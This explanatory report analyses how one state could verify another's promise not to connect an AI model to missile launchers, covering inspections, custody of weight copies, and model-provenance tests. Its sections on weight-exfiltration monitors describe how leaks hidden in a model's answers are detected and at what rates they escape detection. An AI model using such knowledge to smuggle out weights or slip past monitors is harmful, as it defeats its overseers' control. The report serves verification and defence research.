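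| B's suspicion before the inspection | After a clean result, $s = 1$ | After a clean result, $s = 0.5$ | After a clean result, $s = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 30% | 2% | 18% | 29% |
| 60% | 7% | 44% | 59% |

Better inspections at S barely help when $s$ is low. With $s = 0.05$ and a starting suspicion of 30%, raising $d$ from 0.95 to a perfect 1 lowers the final suspicion by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

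Repeat visits have the same limit. Take $s = 0.5$ and five clean visits in a row. B can then be nearly certain that S itself is clean, but it should still be about 18% suspicious, because if the connection is somewhere else, all five visits will be clean. If B mistakenly treated each visit as an independent 47.5% chance of catching a cheat, its suspicion would fall from 30% to under 2%.

The assumption that an honest state always passes is generous too. Suppose inspectors wrongly reported a violation at 5% of the sites that had no forbidden connection ($s = 0.05$), perhaps because they misread a harmless cable. A clean result would still leave B's suspicion at about 29%. But a reported violation would raise it only to about 45%, rather than to certainty, because more than three-quarters of such reports would be false alarms.

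### Why the cheating is unlikely to be at S

B cannot estimate $s$ by counting A's computer rooms, because A chooses where to cheat. If the two states agree to inspect only S, a government that wants a secret connection knows which place to avoid. The chance that it uses S is then well below S's share of A's computing. That chance might not be zero, since one part of a government may not know what another has promised, and some officials are careless.

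Surprise would raise $s$ if B could choose among many sites and A had to pick its site first, but B can choose only among sites it knows about. In Iraq, the inspectors found the convoy because satellite photographs and other intelligence had led them to sites Iraq had not declared.

How far $s$ falls also depends on how easily A can set up M somewhere else. A state can easily afford the computing. An H100, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model fits on sixteen of them, or two ordinary AI servers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders can find hidden computing sites of various sizes. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. A site with the computing power of 100 H100s fits in a twelve-metre shipping container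 and has no noticeable external cooling, and its electricity use would not stand out among millions of ordinary businesses.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated system for finding data centres in satellite images. In a small sample, it found every site above ten megawatts and missed all four below that size. They warn that the ten-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a second copy of M would need far less power than the smallest site they consider. They conclude that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, a verification system "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

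The launch system is the harder part, because A would have to connect M to it, test the connection and train crews to use it, all in secret. Anyone involved could leak the plan, and a badly tested connection would endanger A as well as B. These are probably much bigger obstacles than the price of the chips, but A would face most of them at S too, so cheating elsewhere may be only slightly harder than cheating at S.

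### What the promise says about A's intentions

Even before the inspectors arrive, A's willingness to sign is good evidence of honest intentions if honest states are much more likely to sign than states that mean to cheat. When evasion is easy, both kinds of state will sign, so B learns little from A's signature.

Suppose that 95% of honest states would make the promise about S, and so would 85% of those planning a secret connection elsewhere. If B's suspicion starts at 30%, A's signature lowers it only to 28%. If a promise were harder to evade, perhaps 80% of honest states would sign it but only 20% of would-be cheats, and A's signature would lower B's suspicion to about 10%. These figures are also invented, but they show that B should consider how much more likely honest states are to sign than cheats, and not just how burdensome the promise is.

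Letting B's inspectors into an early-warning site does not show that A is honest. It exposes A's secrets to a rival, so it does show that A badly wants to reassure B. But a cheating government may want to reassure B even more than an honest one does, and it would expose the same secrets by letting the inspectors in.

The narrow wording weakens the signal further. If B found a copy of M wired to launchers at another base, A could truthfully say it had promised nothing about that base. B would be furious, but A would not have broken its word, so a government that cared about its reputation for keeping agreements would have less to lose.

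B can learn more from a state's refusal to make an easy promise than from the promise itself. With the first set of figures, 5% of honest states and 15% of would-be cheats would refuse, so a refusal would raise B's suspicion from 30% to 56%. B may therefore have good reason to ask for the promise about S even if it expects to learn little from a yes.

### When a promise about one site is informative

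B learns much more if M can run in only a few places. A small country might have a single data centre capable of running a very large model, and B could be fairly sure that no other existed. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult, though not impossible, to hide a site with the power of 100,000 H100s. If M needed that much computing to run, $s$ would be high. But most models need far fewer chips to run than to train, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so an inspection that convinces B this year might not in three years.

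The promise also gives B more assurance if connecting M at a second site would be slow and expensive. If M depended on radar data that reached only S, A would have to send the data on to the second site, and B's monitoring at S might detect the new traffic. But if several command posts already received the same data, A could connect a copy of M at another one without changing anything at S.

How much an inspection reassures B depends most on why B is worried. The calculations above assume that A would move a secret connection away from the inspectors. But B may be less afraid of A's plans than of an accidental launch set off by a misread radar echo at S. A does not want that either, so it has no reason to rebuild the dangerous link elsewhere. If S is the only place where M reads warning data, a careless connection would have to be there, so $s$ would be close to 1. With the same figures as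 before, a clean inspection would then lower B's suspicion from 30% to about 2%.

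## Copies of the weights and how they might be tracked

If State B fears a deliberate secret link, it needs to know where else M could run, and that depends on who has the weights. Suppose M is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. A network link of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, could copy it in

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}} = 800\ \text{seconds}$$

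or a little over 13 minutes. The copy would fit on one portable drive. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may find it easy to confirm that a data centre is secure enough to prevent the theft of chips, but harder to confirm the much higher level of security that weights need.

A slower link would delay copying M over the network, but it would not affect copying by portable drive. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting the connections between groups of chips to about 1 megabit per second, to stop the groups from joining up for a large training run. That is enough for text going in and out, but a copy of M would take 93 days to cross a link that slow.

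Copies are also a normal part of running a model. Every deployment loads its own copy of the weights, and engineers keep backups and save intermediate versions during training. If State A runs M in two hundred places, it has at least two hundred legitimate copies, and B is trying to detect an unauthorized copy beyond those.

### Proving possession and proving there is no second copy

Cryptographers use a proof of retrievability to check that somebody still has a particular file. In a simple version, A divides M into a million blocks of one megabyte, hashes each block, and combines the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, until only one hash is left. B keeps that final hash. Later, B picks some blocks at random, and A has to produce them along with the other hashes B needs to recalculate the final one. If A had lost 1% of the blocks, 460 random picks would have a 99% chance of including a missing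 one ($1 - 0.99^{460}$). More elaborate versions let A pass the test without showing B what is in the blocks.

The final hash has to come from the real M, because otherwise A could register a file of random numbers and keep that instead. To rule this out, B's experts would have to test the model and hash the same file on the same occasion.

None of this helps B find out whether A has a second copy. Suppose A has two and uses only the first to answer B's questions. Let $T_1$ be everything B receives when A has one copy, and $T_2$ everything it receives when A has two and ignores one of them. For any possible set of answers $t$,

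$$\Pr(T_2 = t) = \Pr(T_1 = t)$$

so the answers give B no reason to change its mind about the second copy. A cleverer question would not help either, because A can ignore the second copy whatever B asks. B can get proof that one particular machine has erased M, for example by making the machine fill its entire memory with random data that B supplies and then read it back. That covers only the machine in front of the inspectors.

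Nuclear inspectors can detect a diversion by comparing the uranium that enters a plant with the uranium that leaves it. Copying M leaves the original intact, so B can't detect a copy by looking for a shortfall. B has to rely instead on the file's history, including which machines could read it since it was created and who was watching them. Scher and Thiergart describe four ways of controlling this.

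### Keeping the weights in one monitored data centre

In the simplest scheme, M stays in the data centre where A trained it, or in a small number of centres that both states know about. Users elsewhere send requests and get answers back. The scheme needs a register of data centres, very good security and probably continuous monitoring of that security. If it works, M runs only in places that B's monitors can watch.

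The main difficulty is that the monitors have to guard against the state that owns the building, whereas ordinary security assumes the owner is on the defenders' side. Scher and Thiergart want protection against insiders working for the host country, and suggest that countries collaborate on it. But B's engineers would have to know the building's defences well to trust them, and that knowledge would also help B steal M.

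Site S poses another problem. Scher and Thiergart, like Harack and colleagues, would keep AI data centres away from military sites, so S would probably have to send its radar data to the monitored centre and wait for M's assessment. An enemy could then disrupt A's warning system by cutting a cable or bombing one building. A's generals are unlikely to accept this arrangement for early warning, though A might accept it for a commercial model.

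### What one holder can switch off

Events in June 2026 showed how much control the holder of hosted weights can have. On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to restrict them (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. This included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

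Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer because it could not easily sort its users by nationality. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) shows. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return the next day.

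Anthropic could do this because its customers only sent requests to the models and did not have the weights, so they could not keep running copies. The control was crude, since Anthropic found it easier to cut off everyone than to cut off only foreigners, but it was fast and worked worldwide.

Customers could confirm that the public service had stopped, but not whether Anthropic was still running the models internally or how many copies of the weights existed. State A could likewise switch M off for all its ordinary users, and B could confirm this, while a copy kept running at a missile base. The episode also gave governments a reason to want their own copies of the models they depend on, because users in allied countries lost Fable through an order their own governments had no part in.

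### Weights that only approved chips can unlock

Another scheme lets the file be copied anywhere but makes it useless on most machines. Each approved chip contains a secret number, called a private key, and has a matching public key that anyone may know. A encrypts M with the public keys of the approved chips, so only those chips can decrypt and run it. B can then track chips instead of files, which is much easier because inspectors can count chips and put cameras on them.

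The scheme fails if someone extracts a private key, because the key would unlock M on any machine. Scher and Thiergart think the scheme is unlikely to survive physical attacks unless engineers harden the chips considerably. A key is also tiny, so its theft would be much harder to notice than that of a terabyte of weights.

A more basic weakness is that M must exist unencrypted before anyone can encrypt it. If A trained M on its own machines, it could encrypt one copy for the approved chips and keep another unencrypted. Even if A kept no other copy, B would know only which chips could run M, and would still have to inspect each chip's site to learn where the output went.

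### Running one part of every computation at a monitored centre

Scher and Thiergart's third idea, which they call speculative, is to keep one part of the model only at a monitored centre. A large language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which takes in numbers from the layer below and passes new ones up. Suppose M has 100 layers, and only the centre has the weights for layer 50. A's own machines run the first 49 layers and send the resulting numbers to the centre, which runs layer 50 and sends its output back for A's machines to finish. A could keep the other 99 layers at secret sites, but M would not work without the centre, so the monitors would know about every use.

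A model usually writes one token at a time, and each token has to go through all the layers, so a 500-token answer would need about 500 round trips to the centre. At a twentieth of a second per trip, that adds 25 seconds.

A could also try to do without the centre by training a new layer to imitate the missing one. Every request would give A another example of layer 50's input and output. Scher and Thiergart accept that the scheme works only if the missing part is very hard to reconstruct or replace, but a single layer may not be hard enough.

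The monitors would also have trouble telling what A was using M for, because they would see only intermediate numbers and no text. To address this, Scher and Thiergart propose that A send its inputs and outputs as well, and that the centre re-run a small fraction of the full computations to check that they match. The centre would need all of M's weights to do this, so A would have to trust it with them.

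### Chips that refuse unapproved models

The most ambitious scheme controls the chips that could run the file, rather than the file itself. An international authority would need control over nearly all the AI chips in the world. Scher and Thiergart favour a design called a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, in which a secure processor sits beside each AI chip and can block what it does. An enclosure around both disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The secure processor would stop the chip from running any model the authority had not approved. A hidden copy of M would then have no chips to run on, although the authority would also need a way to recognise M after small changes to its weights.

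A scheme that covers nearly every AI chip has to account for them all, which is a large task. How many chips matter depends on the model. Scher and Thiergart think the restrictions might be feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needs a lot of hardware to run, such as more than 64 cutting-edge chips, but probably infeasible for one that runs on consumer hardware. A one-terabyte M would fit on sixteen H100s, so restricting it would be harder than in their 64-chip example.

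Restricting the faster chips may be enough for most purposes if consumer hardware can run a model only very slowly. It might not be enough here, because a missile takes half an hour to arrive and A might accept waiting five minutes for an answer.

### How soon the schemes could be ready

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart roughly estimated how difficult each scheme would be and how long it would take to design and implement. "Medium" means that a scheme needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year.

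| Scheme | Estimate in November 2024 | Would it stop a copy that A had already hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay in one monitored data centre | Medium, 1–5 years | No |
| Only approved chips can unlock the weights | Medium for its main parts: 1–4 years for secure areas on chips, 1–5 years for tamper-proof chips | No, if A kept an unencrypted file |
| One layer runs at a monitored centre | Medium, 1–5 years | No, if A kept all the layers |
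| Chips refuse unapproved models | Medium, 2–6 years | Yes, on the chips that have the restriction |

The estimates assume political will like that of the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. Governments have made no such effort since, so B should not read "1–5 years" as a forecast that a scheme will be ready by 2029.

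Since 2024, secure areas have become able to span several linked chips, as a large encrypted model would require, but someone with physical access can still defeat them. The traffic recorder that Cankaya and colleagues propose for data centres is only a design so far.

### Detecting weights that leak out in a model's answers

Even a well-guarded data centre has to send out the model's answers, which can carry hidden pieces of the weights. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) worked out how tightly a monitor could limit this leakage.

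Their method relies on how a language model generates text. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed should produce the same answer every time, apart from rounding differences. In the team's experiments, those differences left only about 2% of tokens open to doubt.

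A logging system records every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate verification server checks a random sample using a trusted copy of the model. The server reads each recorded answer in a single pass, which takes much less computing than generating it again, and calculates how likely an honest server would have been to choose each token. It flags tokens that rounding differences would not easily explain.

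If 1% of answers contained hidden data, a random sample of a few hundred would almost certainly include one of them, as with the missing blocks. A leaker who wants to avoid detection has to use tokens that the checker accepts, which limits how much data each answer can carry. If the checker would accept $n$ different tokens at some point in an answer, the leaker's choice among them can convey at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or zero if only one token is acceptable. Adding up these amounts gives an upper limit on the leak, whatever method the leaker uses to hide the data.

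The team tested four openly available models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used 500 real user prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling was under 0.5% of what the text could otherwise have carried, so a leak would take at least 200 times as long. If a data centre sent out one terabyte of text a day, a thief would need more than 200 days instead of one to get a one-terabyte model out. (Rinberg and colleagues write the daily traffic as "1000Gb" in one place, which normally means gigabits, but only the terabyte figure they use elsewhere gives a starting point of one day.)

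It is less clear how often the checker flags honest tokens. Rinberg and colleagues put the false-positive rate for this result at under 1% in their abstract and at 0.01% in their introduction. In a million honest tokens, the first rate would allow up to 10,000 false flags, and the second would produce about 100. Even 0.01% is too high for a monitor that raises the alarm at the first flag, because about seven honest tokens in every 70,000 would set it off. Rinberg and colleagues leave the operator to decide how to combine the flags.

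Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, supply a way to combine evidence from many answers. They first run a server that they know to be honest and count how many answers contain a token that differs from the expected one by more than rounding usually explains. From this they calculate $q$, a cautious upper estimate of the honest rate. The monitor then starts with a score of 1, and after each new answer it multiplies the score by

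$$1 + \lambda (A - q)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer contains such a token and 0 if it does not. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score reacts. The monitor chooses it from earlier answers only, and sets it to zero unless those answers have shown more mismatches than $q$ would predict.

On honest traffic the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200. Adding 0.5% to allow for the possibility that $q$ is too low brings the bound on the chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitor runs. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for a suspicious mismatch.

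Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models, with 1,000 resampled sequences of 250 answers for each setting. When the simulated leaker did not know the seed, the monitor caught every sequence on every model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms on honest traffic. When the leaker knew the seed, the monitor caught every sequence on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-32B at the fastest leak rate, but few or none at the slowest. On the other two models it caught almost no sequences at any of the three rates, because their honest answers contained many more mismatches.

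The fastest leak that the monitor completely missed carried about 0.03 bits per token. How long it would take to leak a model at that rate depends on the amount of traffic. The 200,000-chip data centre that Cankaya and colleagues consider would leak a one-terabyte model in about eight days at full capacity, while a rack of 72 chips would take nearly 60 years.

### When the owner makes the copy

All this work on leaks is designed for a company that wants to keep its weights from getting out and fears that a thief has taken over its servers. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the verification server is honest, that nobody can tamper with the logs and that the thief cannot physically take the hardware. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also need a period when everyone knows the server is honest, to measure the normal rate of mismatches.

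State B can assume none of this, because State A owns the building, employs the staff and keeps the logs. A can order an engineer to copy the file instead of smuggling M out through M's answers. That copy would be authorised, so security systems that look for unauthorised copying would not flag it.

Leak detection is useful to B only in a data centre where B or a neutral organisation already monitors the doors, cables and staff. With those easier routes closed, M's answers might be A's best remaining way to get M out. Someone both states trust would then have to run the verification server, which needs its own copy of M that must also be guarded.

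A slow leak is also worse for B than for a company. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be worth much by the time the thief has all of it. This applies to a commercial rival, who wants the latest model. But if M can read radar data well enough today, a copy that reaches a missile base in two years will read it just as well.

### Copies made before the monitoring began

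A has already trained M and deployed it at S. If the two states agree to monitor the weights from 1 January, B's monitors can track the file from then on, but they won't learn of a copy on a drive that somebody locked in a safe in December. A could invite inspectors to watch it destroy its spare copies, but they still wouldn't know how many were left.

Backup records and interviews with engineers might reduce B's suspicion, especially if the engineers' accounts agreed. Of the four schemes, only restrictions on chips could stop an old copy from running, and those are the furthest from ready.

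B would be in a better position with M's successor. If A trained the new model in a monitored centre from the first day, there would be no earlier, untracked copies, and the monitors could keep a full history of the weights. Copies of M would also matter less over time if A had less and less reason to use an old model. But for a narrow job such as sorting radar tracks, A might have no reason to upgrade.

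### Open weights

Once somebody publishes the weights, nobody can keep count of the copies. Anyone can download the models in the two leak-detection studies, for example, and run them on their own machines. The publisher cannot take back downloaded files. If it received an order like the one Anthropic received in June, it could shut down its own service, but everyone with a copy could keep running the model.

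If M had open weights, A could still make a meaningful promise not to connect it to the launchers, because A controls the launchers. But B would learn nothing from guarding A's copy of the weights, since A could download another. Even if A kept M's weights secret and followed the strictest custody rules for them, it could use somebody else's open model at the missile base, provided that model could read the radar data well enough.

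## Fine-tuned variants and what counts as the same model

People who download an open model for military use usually alter it first. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, describes ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool that six Chinese researchers presented in a June 2024 paper. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese military's leading research body. The researchers took an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, the open model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on 100,000 military dialogue records. They hoped later versions would help with strategic planning and command decisions.

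Meta's licence banned military use of Llama wherever anyone ran it, so it resembled a promise about the model itself. Meta called a Chinese project's use of Llama unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the ban on a model that anyone could download. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, finds the same difficulty with the military-use ban in Meta's Llama 3 policy (RSIS, 2025).

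The tool may have been of little use. The researchers did not disclose whether it had entered service, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, doubted that so few records could add much ability. The case is a poor guide to what State B would face, because the researchers named Llama in their own paper and nobody had to detect the link. If State A broke its promise, it would publish nothing, and B would have to work out for itself whether a model at a missile base came from M. The two states would also need to have agreed how much alteration turns M into a different model.

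### Ways to alter a model

Fine-tuning usually takes far fewer examples than the original training, but it can slightly change every weight in the model. For instance, State A might fine-tune M on records of missile exercises so that M learns to recommend launch orders as well as assess radar tracks.

A cheaper method, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. If $W$ is one of these, with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA replaces it with

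$$W' = W + UV$$

where $U$ has $n$ rows but only $r$ columns, and $V$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. With $n = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, the original matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while $U$ and $V$ together have 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. An engineer can keep the add-on in a separate file and load it next to M, or add $UV$ to $W$ permanently and save the result as a new model.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same shape, for example by averaging corresponding weights. Compression makes a model smaller. Quantisation does this by storing each weight less precisely, and pruning does it by removing weights or whole layers that contribute little. If M's one-terabyte file uses 16 bits for each weight, cutting that to 4 bits would shrink it to 250 gigabytes. M would then fit on four H100 chips instead of sixteen, making it easier to hide at a missile base.

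*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that people who modify a model can improve its capabilities or compromise its safety features, which can make rules on the original developer ineffective. Any limits State A trained into M could therefore be missing from a variant.

### Why a promise should not name a hash

A hash can confirm that site S still runs the file B's experts examined, but it would be a very bad way to define M in a promise. If A promised never to connect "the model with this hash" to its launchers, A could change the last digit of one weight among hundreds of billions. M would behave as before, but the file would have a new hash, so the promise would no longer apply to it.

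A can produce a new hash without changing the value of any weight. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) lists a change of file format among the alterations that cannot affect a model's behaviour, and this would normally change the hash. A could also reorder the hidden units, the computing units inside each layer. Their order doesn't affect the output as long as each unit keeps its own connections, so a single layer with thousands of units gives A an enormous number of equivalent files, all with different hashes.

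A LoRA add-on in a separate file causes the opposite problem. It changes the model's behavior but leaves M's own file unchanged, so the file's hash still matches. To detect the add-on, attestation at S would have to cover every file the servers load.

State A could promise to register a hash for each new version it makes. This would help B identify the versions A declares, but B would learn nothing about a version A kept off the register. To identify an undeclared version, B needs a way to recognise M's descendants after somebody has altered them.

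### Testing descent from the weights

Models trained separately from scratch start from different random weights, while a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to test whether two models are related. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two sets of weights came from independent random starting points. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of finding at least as close a resemblance if the null hypothesis were true.

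It would be far too expensive to retrain a model many times to learn how much unrelated models resemble each other. Zhu and colleagues shuffle the hidden units of one model instead. If the models are unrelated, the order of the units in one has nothing to do with the order in the other, so shuffling should make no difference to the resemblance on average. But if one model descends from the other, its 500th unit still corresponds to the parent's 500th unit, and shuffling destroys the match. If an examiner makes $T$ shuffled copies and $k$ of them resemble the other model at least as closely as the unshuffled one does, then

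$$p\text{-value} = \frac{k + 1}{T + 1}$$

With 99 shuffled copies, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.01. To get much smaller values without millions of shuffles, the team also paired each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model, measured how closely the pairs kept the original order, and combined the results from all the layers.

The tests covered 21 public models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related according to public records, and the tests identified all 69. The hardest case was probably Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 by training on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The shortcut still gave a p-value of about $10^{-308}$ or less, the limit of what the software could represent. Four unrelated models gave ordinary p-values between 0.16 and 0.60 in the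 same comparison with Llama 2.

State A could defeat this version by shuffling M's hidden units after fine-tuning it. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a more robust test for cases where a model's owner wants to hide its origin. In many recent language models, each layer passes its input through two parallel matrices, and reordering the units of one changes the output unless the other is reordered in the same way. The robust test matches units between the two models using signals from one matrix, matches them again using signals from the other, and checks whether the two matchings agree. If the models are related, the matchings agree even after the units have been shuffled.

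The robust test also works on models of different shapes. It identified the layers Meta kept when it pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-3B. It still detected a descendant of Llama 2 after the team replaced any one of the 32 blocks the test examines with a newly trained block twice as wide. The mathematical guarantee no longer holds, so the results are not exact p-values, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they were distributed roughly as p-values should be.

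### A score that ignores shuffling

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) takes a different approach, which shuffling the hidden units does not affect. A typical language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. Inside block $\ell$, one matrix leads into the hidden units and another leads out, and their product is a square matrix, $P_\ell$. Reordering the hidden units changes both matrices but not $P_\ell$, because the changes cancel in the product.

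Training gives these products a common pattern along the diagonal, even in unrelated models, so Thakur and Khoury remove it:

$$C_\ell = P_\ell - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_\ell)}{n}\, I$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(P_\ell)$ is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, $n$ is the number of rows, and $I$ is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. What remains is specific to the model and its relatives. They write $C_\ell$ out as one long list of numbers and scale it to length 1, which gives the block's signature, $\phi_\ell$. The score for two models $X$ and $Y$ with $L$ blocks each is the average similarity of their signatures:

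$$\operatorname{score}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \phi_\ell^X \cdot \phi_{\pi(\ell)}^Y$$

where $\pi(\ell)$ is the block of $Y$ paired with block $\ell$ of $X$ in the best overall matching. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Thakur and Khoury treat two models as related if their score is higher than any score between the reference model and a set of models that developers trained independently.

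The researchers built two benchmarks by training models whose ancestry they knew. One had 52 pairs of very small networks, and the other had 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters each. The related pairs included fine-tuned, pruned and quantised models, and some with a LoRA add-on merged in. The unrelated pairs included students trained on another model's outputs. The score separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly on both benchmarks. Among the language models, the lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, after pruning had removed 70% of the weights, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.004.

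Thakur and Khoury then compared the public LLaMA-2 7B model with three known descendants and seven unrelated models. Two of the descendants, a chat version and Vicuna, scored 0.995 and 0.996. The third, CodeLlama, had gone through much more training and scored only 0.336. That was still far above the unrelated models, none of which scored more than 0.0004.

Seven comparison models are too few for a strong statistical claim, though. If a suspect model beats all of them, the formal p-value is only guaranteed to be at most one in eight. To reach one in a hundred, B would need 99 independently trained models with the same depth and width as M. Several developers copied LLaMA-2's dimensions, but a secret military model might be the only one with its dimensions. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by using their shuffled copies as the comparison.

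The score also requires both models to have the same depth and width, so A could make it unusable on a variant by removing one layer. A could also train the variant to score low. When Thakur and Khoury tried this on small networks, lowering the score to the threshold reduced performance by about 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. A government that wanted to hide a launch system would probably accept the smaller loss, and perhaps the larger one.

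### Testing descent from the answers

If State A withholds the suspect model's weights but lets State B query the model, B can compare its answers with M's. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same random prompts and count how often they produce the same next token. They repeat this with the suspect and a set of control models known not to be its ancestors. The test identifies the suspect as a descendant of M only if it agrees with M more often than with every control, by more than chance would easily explain.

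The team tested more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion parameters. In the harder task of picking a model's parent out of a list, with 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the links to a parent that the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real links. When the team named one suspected parent in advance, as B would, almost every reported link was real, but the test missed about as many real links as before.

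The test's reliability depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, the share of reported descents that were real fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied set. To test a model that reads radar tracks, B would want controls that also read radar tracks, because two such models may give similar answers simply from doing the same job, and comparing them with ordinary chatbots could make them look related. Other countries' early-warning models would be ideal controls, but their owners are unlikely to lend them.

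The misses are a bigger problem for B than the false alarms. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that the model on a launch computer descends from M, and that the test misses 15% of descendants and never raises a false alarm. A negative result would lower that chance to about 6%. But Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test mainly on models whose makers were not trying to evade it, and they expect heavy modification or deliberate disguise to weaken it. If A had altered the model so that the test missed it 80% of the time, a negative result would lower the chance only to about 26%.

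### What State B would need

| Test | What the examiner needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Both sets of weights, with the same architecture | Fails if the owner reorders the hidden units |
| Zhu and colleagues, robust version | Both sets of weights | No exact p-values |
| Thakur and Khoury | Both sets of weights, with the same depth and width, and independent models of that shape | Few comparison models, and the owner can train the score down |
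| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from suitable controls | Misses some descendants even when nobody is hiding them |

All these tests require access to the suspect model. If A has secretly connected a variant of M to its launchers, it can hide the variant or refuse to let B examine it, and a better test would not help B.

A might agree to run a test inside a secure computing facility that showed B only the result. B would then need to know that A had submitted the weights the launch computer uses, not an unrelated model trained for the test. The traffic recorder that Cankaya and colleagues propose could help, because the facility could check whether the submitted weights reproduce the launch computer's recorded outputs. But B would need a recorder at the missile base, and A would have to admit that it used a model there.

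It is also unclear how well the tests would work on M. The largest models that Zhu and colleagues examined had 70 billion parameters, and M may be many times that size. This may not matter much for tests on weights, since a larger network gives them more units to compare. A determined opponent is more worrying, because the researchers simulated some attacks but did not try the tests against a government with its own AI experts, copies of the published tests and months to find a disguise that passed them all.

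A positive result could also be disputed, because the tests on weights cannot distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. Suppose A fine-tuned an open model to make M, and separately fine-tuned the same open model to make the launch system's model. The tests would show that the two are related, but A could truthfully reply that neither descends from the other. B would need either A's training records to check this or a promise that also covered M's siblings.

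### How much change makes a new model?

Suppose B finds a model connected to the launchers, and A admits that it made the model by fine-tuning M on missile exercises, using 1% of the compute used to train M, and then compressing the result to fit on four chips. A argues that its promise covered M, and that this variant, M2, is a new model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues, who studied the same question for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, conclude that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of when an altered model becomes a distinct one. They compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after all its parts have been replaced. A and B would therefore have to write into the promise a rule for when an altered model still counts as the same one. The rule could depend on the model's descent, the amount of further training, or what the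 model can do.

Under a lineage rule, the promise covers every model whose weights descend from M's, however much anyone has changed them. A's admission is enough to show that M2 is covered. If A denied the connection and B could examine the weights, the robust test of Zhu and colleagues would probably show it. The rule is awkward to apply to merged models. If A averaged M with another model and gave M a share of only 5%, the result would derive partly from M's weights but might behave very little like M. The states could set a minimum share, but A would then have a reason to stay just below it.

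Under a compute rule, whether a variant counts as the same model depends on how much further training it has had. The states might borrow a threshold from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting how it works. As a rough criterion, the guidelines also treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

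If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines use a third of a fixed amount instead. For models in the highest-risk class, that amount is $10^{25}$ operations, so the threshold is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the one-third threshold.

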